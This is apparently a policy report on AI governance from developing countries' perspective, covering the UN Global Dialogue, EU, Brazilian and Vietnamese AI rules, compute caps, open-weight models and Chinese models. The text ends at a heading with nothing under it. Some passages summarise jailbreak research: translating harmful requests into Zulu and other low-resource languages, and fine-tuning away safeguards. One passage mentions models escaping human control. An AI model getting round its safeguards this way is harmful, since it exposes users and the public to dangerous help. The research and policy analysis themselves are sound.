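Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries hold a majority. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, both non-binding and both by consensus. The United States led the first, adopted in March. It focuses on safe and trustworthy AI that respects human rights, and also asks governments to help developing countries benefit from AI. China led the second, adopted in July. It focuses on building AI capacity in developing countries, and also calls for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats often use similar words to complain about American technology restrictions, but the resolution does not single out any country.

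In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In it, they promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, and asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

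The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and come from every region. More than 2,600 people applied, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues note that the chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Even so, the panel's findings on the concentration of computing power were politically useful to developing countries. The Group of 77 said in Geneva that the findings confirmed concerns it had raised all along.

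### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 participants attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Some participants had more difficulty than others getting to Geneva. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates kept their experts out of international meetings. Time was also short, and the chairs closed the ministers' session by apologizing to those who had not yet spoken, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

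The meeting produced no commitments. In a summary published by the UN, the co-chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence". Participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries built capacity as well as gaining access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determined who benefited. They also agreed on the need to protect human rights, especially children's, and to cooperate internationally. Few governments would object to any of this, and the co-chairs do not say in the summary who should pay for the missing capacity.

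UN agencies launched a directory of their AI work. It lists 623 projects for building AI capacity, but only 87 involve more than one UN body. The agencies offer mostly software tools and research, with much less training.

The United States had opposed the UN's role well before the meeting. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Kratsios (2026), the White House adviser who rejected global governance of AI, gave his reasons later that month at the AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in forums such as the UN Dialogue. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries, and that AI governance "must be local". That last argument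 is hard to reconcile with the customer checks that the November rule requires of data centres abroad.

The United States still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva. She said at the Dialogue that AI's benefits depended on widespread adoption and that voluntary cooperation with companies was the only security approach agile enough to work. She also offered to spread American AI to partner countries.

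### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries' demands appear in several documents. Uruguay delivered a statement in Geneva for the Group of 77 and China (2026). The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries own jointly, published its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The African Union has a 2024 AI strategy, and the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. The New Delhi summit ended with a declaration endorsed by the United States, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations.

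All these texts support wider access to AI, but they differ on how to pay for it. The Group of 77 wants to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice. The South Centre asks governments to set up a Global Fund on AI. The New Delhi declaration includes a charter on spreading AI's basic resources more widely, but the charter is voluntary, so no one has to contribute. African governments have also looked for money within Africa. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration that came with a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

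Technology transfer means sharing equipment, designs or know-how with countries that lack them, often on easier terms than the market offers. The Group of 77 says technology transfer must remain part of international cooperation, while the South Centre wants governments to make it mandatory. BRICS leaders wanted to balance it against the protection of intellectual property. A mandate would be hard to carry out because private companies own most of the technology and the United States would have to change its law or sign a treaty. The South Centre's request for more open-source AI is more realistic, since some companies already publish their models.

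Developing countries also want policy space to regulate AI in their own way. The South Centre asks for "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning national rules that work together without being identical. The African Union's strategy shows how those rules might differ. Okolo and Raji explain that it treats electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of indigenous knowledge as risks of AI, alongside more familiar problems such as bias and unemployment. Some rich countries accept the general point. The Dutch minister told the Dialogue that interoperability did not mean one rulebook for the world.

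Developing countries agree less about data. The South Centre worries that foreign companies train AI on a country's data and then sell the product back to that country. It wants to classify training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries control its use and share the benefits. Mali's minister made a similar demand in Geneva, and Pakistan's minister described data as a national asset that the state holds in trust for its people. BRICS leaders called for fair payment for data that AI companies use. The Group of 77 was much more cautious, saying only that it saw merit in exploring "Data for Development".

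It is probably cautious partly because its members disagree. Singapore, for example, used its speech to promote common rules for moving data across borders in Southeast Asia. Treating data like oil or copper also has practical limits, because anyone can copy data without using it up, and companies have already collected much of what is on the public internet. A government has more to bargain with if it holds records that nobody else has, such as medical scans or recordings in a language with little written material.

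Developing countries want an equal say in the rules. The Group of 77 wants the UN to be the main forum because all countries belong to it, and the BRICS statement also gives the UN the central role. The South Centre also asks for developing countries to help set technical standards and design the tests used to decide whether an AI system is safe. Those tests affect what companies build, and a model that behaves well in English may still give dangerous advice in Hausa.

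### Why does the Group of 77 not mention export controls?

In its AI statement, the Group of 77 asks for technology, infrastructure and computing capacity but does not mention export controls. Its annual ministerial declarations regularly condemn unilateral sanctions on developing countries, so the group does not generally avoid criticising Washington. The negotiations over the AI statement were private, so any explanation for the omission is an inference.

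Timing is probably part of the reason. In July 2026 most of the group's members could still buy American chips without a licence, and for many of them electricity and money were more urgent problems. Malawi's minister listed unreliable power, poor connections, expensive data and a shortage of digital skills, but did not mention licences.

The group's members also have different interests. Tanner and colleagues report that, less than two weeks earlier, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama had joined India, Singapore and two Gulf states in the American-led Pax Silica. A statement on behalf of 134 countries has to be acceptable to all of them, and a direct attack on American controls might not have been. The votes on China's peaceful-uses resolutions showed a similar split.

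Even China criticized American pressure only indirectly. Its ambassador in Geneva said that countries had the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The remark concerned the freedom to buy Chinese products at least as much as access to American ones.

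The omission shows that, four months before the November rule, opposing the controls was not a priority the whole group could agree on, though it does not show that developing countries accept them. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, will be the first since five of its members came under the new licence requirement.

### Development first, or safety first?

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU says governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. The ranking covers all governments, not just those of developing countries, and it does not simply set the South against the North. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil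 society sent more than any other group.

Indonesia's minister summed up the governments' case by asking for "capacity before compliance". Indonesia was objecting to international standards that a country lacks the staff and equipment to meet. Malawi's minister made the same complaint: "We lack the scale, yet we are expected to meet the same high standards." Indonesia's minister was not calling for weak regulation, and in the same speech described an Indonesian rule that keeps children under 16 off high-risk online platforms. The minister said that platforms had deactivated about 5 million accounts in five months.

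But AI can harm people long before their government is ready to regulate it. Deepfakes and automated scams can reach people in countries that have no data centres. Richardson reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has warned that online harms are worse for children who do not speak English. Countries with few regulators may therefore need safer products from abroad sooner than countries with many. The Group of 77 endorses transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and says that poorer countries need practical support to put them into effect.

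Civil society groups from developing countries want more than this. Before the meeting, two of their networks issued a joint statement condemning "AI extractivism", their term for an industry that uses the South's minerals, water and cheap labour while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they want richer countries to accept greater responsibilities, as in climate agreements, and governments to adopt a binding UN treaty on human rights abuses by companies. They also want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI for social scoring, spyware, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons.

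Such a moratorium would restrict governments in developing countries as well as foreign companies. A state may want policy space to help local companies or to put facial recognition cameras in its capital. Civil society groups therefore have reason to distrust a demand their own governments make in the name of development. After the meeting, five coalitions repeated the point in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which asks governments to treat AI as a matter of human rights and not only of development. They also complained that there had been few chances to speak directly with governments.

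Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, question whether wider access to AI is the right aim. They say the UN assumes that more AI is good for poor countries, without asking who profits or whether AI works well in development projects. Their criticism is a useful check on large spending plans, but it is weaker for services that have already proved useful, such as the Indian programme that screens people for diabetic eye disease.

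Governments in the South also differ in what they want. China presents itself as a provider of help and calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, though it is building its own AI organisation. India wants to close gaps in capacity, but its minister did not ask the Dialogue for a fund or for technology transfer. India has other ways to be heard, as a guest of the G7, a member of Pax Silica and the host of its own summit. Smaller states depend more on the UN. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, asked the leading AI countries to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". Bahrain was studying a possible global treaty on AI.

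Costa Rica's more modest proposal, as Chatham House describes it, is for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would use common terms, comparable risk categories and a shared way to report incidents. A company in a small country could then show that its product was safe without paying for new tests in every market. The proposal would need little money, and the United States and China would not have to agree on anything larger.

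### Can the United Nations deliver money or chips?

The Global Fund for AI was still a proposal when ministers met in July 2026. In a report on voluntary financing, the Secretary-General had recommended the fund, a platform for coordinating donors, a way to donate goods and services, and a network of training centres. The network has made the most progress. Senegal's minister spoke on the network's behalf in Geneva and named Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan and Kenya among the countries taking part. Pakistan and Zimbabwe urged governments to move ahead with the fund, but the Group of 77's joint statement did not mention it by name.

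At the New Delhi summit, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. Kratsios told the same summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The fund would equal about a day and a half of that spending. It could buy 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each for more than 100 countries to share. Together, those chips would have about a fifteenth of the computing power at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. The money would go further on training, local-language data and a few shared machines for researchers. Exporters would still need any licence BIS requires, whoever was paying.

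Rich countries already offer money outside the UN, and usually choose what it is for. Kratsios announced AI programmes at several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, to help developing countries pay for imports of American AI technology. Britain told the Dialogue that it was supporting 13 AI laboratories in Africa and Asia and tools in more than 40 African languages. A developing country may get help sooner this way than by waiting for a UN fund, but it has less say over what the money buys.

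Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Chatham House agrees that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and thinks it would be most useful for linking existing initiatives and helping other countries agree on technical standards. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy experts, some of whom thought the Geneva talks had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

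The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Guterres, who has championed both the Dialogue and the fund, leaves office at the end of 2026. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone but might give it less priority. UN members will review the Global Digital Compact at about the time of the New York session and could use the review to extend the Dialogue or let it end.

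## How do other AI rules made in rich countries affect developing countries?

UN texts on AI are not binding, but the European Union can fine a company in Nairobi under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU. It also applies when a company runs a system elsewhere and a customer in the EU uses the results, as when an Indian contractor scores loan applications for a German bank.

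### What the EU asks of a small exporter

Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A Kenyan start-up that sells a German employer a program to rank job applicants, for example, must assess the risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the program. It also needs a quality management system, an entry in an EU database and a representative in the EU. It can check its own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside body to certify hiring software.

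In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. But a study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000. A large software company probably has one already, but a start-up with ten employees may not.

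Under the EU AI Act, small companies can submit simpler documents and face lower maximum fines. However, only those with an office or branch in the EU get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay helps foreign exporters as much as European companies.

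### Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law

EU rules can also spread when other countries copy them, which scholars call the Brussels effect. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan exporters will first follow the AI Act to keep their European customers, then lobby for the same rules at home so that local competitors bear the same costs. The paper warns of "regulatory imperialism". Okolo and Raji report a related criticism, that EU-style rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity.

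Brazil and Vietnam have both borrowed from the EU AI Act. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, says that Vietnam's law takes many of its concepts from the EU act. *Brazil's AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, traces several Brazilian provisions to it.

The table's details on Brazil come from Barbieri Advogados and from Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). The details on Vietnam come from the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

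| Provision | Brazil (Senate text, December 2024) | Vietnam (law passed December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A bill, waiting in the lower house | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Banned uses | Include social scoring by the state, predicting crime from personality, autonomous weapons and most live biometric identification in public | Include harmful deception, exploiting vulnerable people, and fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order |
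| High-risk uses | Include hiring, school admissions, welfare, medical diagnosis and border control | 46 listed systems, 31 of them in transport; the rest include automated lending and exams, but not hiring |
| Checks before use | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, with public conclusions | The provider classifies the system, notifies a ministry and shows that it meets the rules; some systems need outside certification |
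| Rights of people affected by high-risk systems | To an explanation, a challenge and human review | To general information and risk warnings |
| Compensation for harm | Unclear whether victims must prove fault | The organisation using a high-risk system usually pays, even if it followed the rules |
| Copyright | Developers disclose and pay for protected works | No payment rule; existing copyright law applies |
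| Main regulator | The data protection authority, working with sector regulators | The Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Maximum fine | R$50 million or 2% of Brazilian revenue | Left to the government to set |
| Help for small companies | Priority access to sandboxes | Free templates, help with assessment costs, vouchers for computing power |

On 30 April 2026, Vietnam's government adopted criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, which took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* (2026). The high-risk list took effect on 15 August. Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact in Vietnam, and those whose systems require certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative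 there.

Brazil's AI bill has stalled. The leaders of the Chamber of Deputies planned a vote for 27 May 2026, but political deadlock, disputed provisions and the coming elections prevented it, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June the Chamber's president said progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that on 5 November the committee was still waiting for the opinion of the deputy in charge. If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate must consider it again. Most provisions would start two years after publication, so even a law passed in 2027 would not fully apply until 2029.

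The bill's reach abroad is also unclear. Barbieri Advogados read it as covering any system that has effects in Brazil, but The Rio Times considers it unsettled whether the bill would apply to American developers.

### Imported rules or a free choice?

The Guatemalan prediction does not fit what happened in Brazil. Instead of campaigning for European standards, Brazil's national industry confederation persuaded the Senate's lead negotiator to remove protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs. Much of the pressure for stricter rules also came from Brazilians. The Chamber had passed a lighter AI bill in 2021, before the EU finished its law, and civil society groups and legal scholars criticised the bill for protecting people's rights too weakly.

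The 2024 bill attracted unusually broad support, from the banking federation to musicians such as Chico Buarque and Caetano Veloso. Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation helped draft the bill, add that more than 35,000 people backed it on a parliamentary website, though these self-selected supporters cannot show what a country of more than 200 million people wants. Demand for protection has continued, and in June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a separate bill giving consumers a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

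Brazilian lawmakers also changed what they borrowed from the EU AI Act. The Act mainly regulates companies and leaves individual rights largely to data protection law, whereas the Brazilian bill has its own chapter on rights. The bill also provides for payments to copyright holders, which the Act does not.

In Vietnam, a one-party state, there is less evidence of public demand. The government seems to have chosen the parts of the European model that suited it and added rules of its own. The law requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure, and its ban on fake content is broad enough for officials to use against critics. India's government, by contrast, concluded in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now.

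The worry about enforcement is better founded than the charge of imperialism. Brazil's data protection authority began work in 2020 and issued its first significant penalty in 2023. The law firm Barbieri Advogados thinks serious enforcement of an AI law might not begin until 2030 or later. Meanwhile, existing regulators are writing narrower rules. Since August 2026, Brazil's medical council has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. A country with few regulators might do better to start with narrow rules like this one than with a general law.

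### Limits on the models themselves

Some safety advocates want governments to restrict open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

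In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any single model. They fear that the most powerful models could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons. They argue that tests of a finished model may miss unforeseen dangers, whereas governments can measure computing power and stop training before the model exists. To enforce the cap, they propose limits built into chips, a global register of chips and their users, export controls and production quotas.

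One ceiling they mention is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would take nearly ten months to reach it. Few organisations in developing countries outside China could spare that many chips, so the ceiling would first restrict American and Chinese companies.

The indirect effects could be wider. Registers and licences would apply to buyers everywhere, and production quotas could raise prices. A cap would also stop companies from training and publishing more powerful open-weight models, which poorer countries could otherwise use for free. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the limit regularly. If the limit falls, it could eventually affect developers in countries such as Brazil and India.

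Gupta and Reddie (2026) say in *The LLM Mirage* that seeking security by keeping computing power scarce means "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. They also argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's military uses small AI models on modest hardware, and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America import surveillance systems that a limit on computing power would not catch.

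These examples show that a training cap would leave many harms unaddressed. But the main reason for proposing a cap is the fear of losing control of much more powerful systems, which the examples do not address. The argument about underdevelopment also applies more strongly to controls on chip sales than to a high training cap. Developing countries would gain from a cap that worked, since an engineered pandemic would probably hit countries with weak health systems hardest.

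### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. The argument has four steps:

1. Most countries lack the computing power to train advanced models.
2. Open-weight models let them run and adapt AI locally without depending on a foreign provider.
3. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation.
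4. Authorities will then see less of how people use AI, so the restriction may reduce safety.

The first step is well supported. The second is true mainly of smaller models, because the largest open-weight ones still need expensive servers.

Gomes's evidence for the third step is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither involved a ban on open-weight models. People would still probably evade one, because copying a file is much easier than smuggling a server. A ban would also have little effect on models people have already downloaded.

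The fourth step is the weakest. Regulators already have almost no way to see someone running an open-weight model on a private computer. If a restriction pushed that person to a commercial cloud, the provider could see more than before. Restricting one exceptionally dangerous model could also be worthwhile even if some copies leaked, since fewer people would have it.

The paradox is therefore a stronger argument against a broad ban than against withholding a few models. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, exempted published weights. Gomes proposes building checks into chips and giving regional bodies such as the African Union a role in verifying them. That would keep open-weight models available, but developing countries would have to trust whoever could change the rules inside the chips.

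### Who gets a new model first?

AI companies also limit who can use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. The launch partners it named were all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Banks in Kenya or Indonesia benefited when these companies fixed widely used software, but most could not use the model to check programs they had written themselves.

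In September 2025, Anthropic, which does not serve China, also began refusing companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia can therefore lose access to Anthropic's models as well as to chips.

Companies' limits on access to their AI do not always favour rich countries. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, excludes developers based in the EU. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription first in India, where the large number of potential customers made it worthwhile.

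### Are models less safe in other languages?

People who do get access may receive a less safe product if they use it in a language other than English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests and gave them to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It gave useful answers to about 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in four languages with little text online, including Zulu, would have received useful answers to 79% of them.

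GPT-4 is now out of date, and more recent results suggest a smaller gap. In June 2025, government safety institutes, including those of Kenya and Singapore, published tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, such as Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The two studies used different models and requests, so they cannot show how much the gap has narrowed.

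In a 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language-model safety, Yong and colleagues found that most research still concentrates on English. Weak testing in other languages can help criminals and also hurt ordinary users, for instance if a model misses a suicidal message that it would have recognised in English.

Developing countries could use their own laws to demand better tests. Vietnam's law does not explicitly require providers to test their systems in Vietnamese, but the government could add this requirement to its technical standards. Smaller markets would have more influence if they worked together. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could share a set of safety tests in Swahili.

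## What alternatives to American chips and models do developing countries have?

Developing countries can replace an American AI model much more easily than an American AI chip. Anyone with a good internet connection can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, but Huawei cannot make enough AI chips even for customers in China. India, Brazil and the African company Cassava are building shared pools of computing power, which mostly run on American chips.

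### What is China offering?

China set out its offer in July 2025 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan's 13 points include help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and cross-border open-source communities. It contains no budget, number of chips or deadlines. A second plan followed in July 2026, and its aims include better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

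*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how Chinese diplomacy, which used to concentrate on infrastructure and technical standards, now also tries to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. The main new institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body to be headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including ten African and twelve Asian ones, signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November it had 38 founding members, China's foreign ministry told Xinhua.

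Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, four months before they came under the new American licence requirement. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* does not list Thailand among the July signatories. Singapore was still considering an invitation when Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, wrote *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) for the newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union has joined, and that India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also stayed out. India itself wants to speak for the Global South.

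WAICO's treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). China ratified first, and the Russian government accepted the treaty in November, the Russian state news outlet Vesti reported. One more ratification would bring it into force. Members have already met in Beijing, where an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and criticised technology restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Four months earlier, the Group of 77 had left export controls out of its AI statement.

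Each WAICO member will have one vote. The council will try to decide by consensus, but if it can't, two-thirds of the members present can pass a decision. If all 38 founding members ratify, a quorum will be 26 members, and as few as 18 could pass a decision. China would therefore have no formal veto. It could still have a great deal of influence by funding the organization, because the treaty does not limit the share of the budget that one donor may provide. Sytnik adds that the treaty does not require a public register of contributions.

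So far China has mostly promised training. President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places over five years for people from developing countries (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). That is about seven a year for each country in the Group of 77. China has also promised 30 countries a weather-warning system, which can save lives, and plans AI cooperation centres with ASEAN and the African Union. None of these offers is a substitute for a supply of chips.

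Graylin thinks China wants to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. He also points out that WAICO's planned work on training and access closely matches what the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would do, and recommends that other countries take part as observers. Joining has few drawbacks for a small state unless Washington makes it choose between the two sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members that also join the Chinese system could lose their place, though this was not yet a formal procedure.

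### Who uses Chinese models?

The best international comparison is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, which estimated visits to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbots. In August 2025 the American sites received about 93% of nearly 8.2 billion visits. Lean puts the Chinese share at around 6%.

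The Chinese share had been higher earlier that year, rising from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Chinese models passed 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11. Wang and Siler-Evans found the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but its estimate fits the RAND data.

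Counting website visits misses much of the use of open-weight models. If a bank in Nairobi downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own server, nobody visits a Qwen website, as the blog Conversable Economist (2026) explains. The bank's customers may not know which model is answering them. Visit counts also leave out software that sends requests directly to a company's model.

Chinese models have a much larger share by other measures, but none of these isolates developing countries. Qwen models had nearly one billion downloads by August 2026 (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Downloads don't show how many people use a model, since one download may serve a million people and an automated system may download the same file many times without anyone using it. Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models,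 peaked at nearly 30% (Shah, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, 2025) but averaged about 13% for the year. OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers, so its figures are weak evidence of what clinics or schools in Zambia use.

Price matters most to organisations that make many requests, since most individuals use free versions. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-quarter as much as American ones. A start-up that pays $1,000 a month for an American model might pay $170 to $250 for a Chinese one.

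Developers who choose Chinese models over American ones give up less performance than they did a few years ago. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, when Chatham House wrote about it in August, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Chinese models have also largely caught up with American ones in the number of languages they support.

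Using a Chinese model carries risks. Chinese regulators require AI systems to avoid politically sensitive topics, so a model may give evasive answers about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Users can change some of this behavior by retraining an open-weight model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report with another House committee that the security of Chinese models can also differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. A hidden weakness would matter more to a ministry that uses a model to write software than to a school that uses it to translate textbooks.

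### Could China or the United States cut off Chinese models?

China has begun drafting AI export controls that resemble the American ones. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need permission to transfer a model's core technology abroad if they had trained the model on "important data" and it either had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best on certain measures, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to stop people from using advanced AI to attack infrastructure and government systems.

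The proposal is less strict on open models. It would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that people abroad could also keep using many Chinese models through websites and apps. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

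ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that applied immediately and lasts until the final rules take effect. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had received clearance to take their models abroad, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing an account linked to Chinese state television. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not closing off its models but has made clear that it can.

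US officials and members of Congress have discussed restricting Chinese models. The House report recommends banning them from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committee chairmen believe China distributes open models to make other countries dependent. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, but which later cost billions of dollars to remove.

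The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese developers that steal intellectual property through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. But by November the administration had not restricted Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Business Standard reported that a source at a leading Chinese AI laboratory was worried Congress might make it illegal to download Chinese models.

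An American ban on downloads would not directly apply to a Kenyan company using its own server in Nairobi. It could still make the models harder to get, because many developers download them from Hugging Face, an American company, or rent them through American clouds. The civil society networks whose statement Lean describes similarly point out that open models depend on privately owned hosting. Alibaba runs a rival download site, so a ban would probably be an inconvenience for most experienced developers. A small organisation that relies on Amazon to run the model might have to change supplier.

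Whichever government acted, users could keep running the models they had already copied, but they would lose future versions and security fixes, and a model can become outdated within a year. Cronin, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that China's combination of models, standards, training and infrastructure is a "tech trap". The warning is more convincing for data centres full of Huawei equipment than for a downloaded model, which a company can often replace by changing its software.

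### Can countries buy Huawei chips instead?

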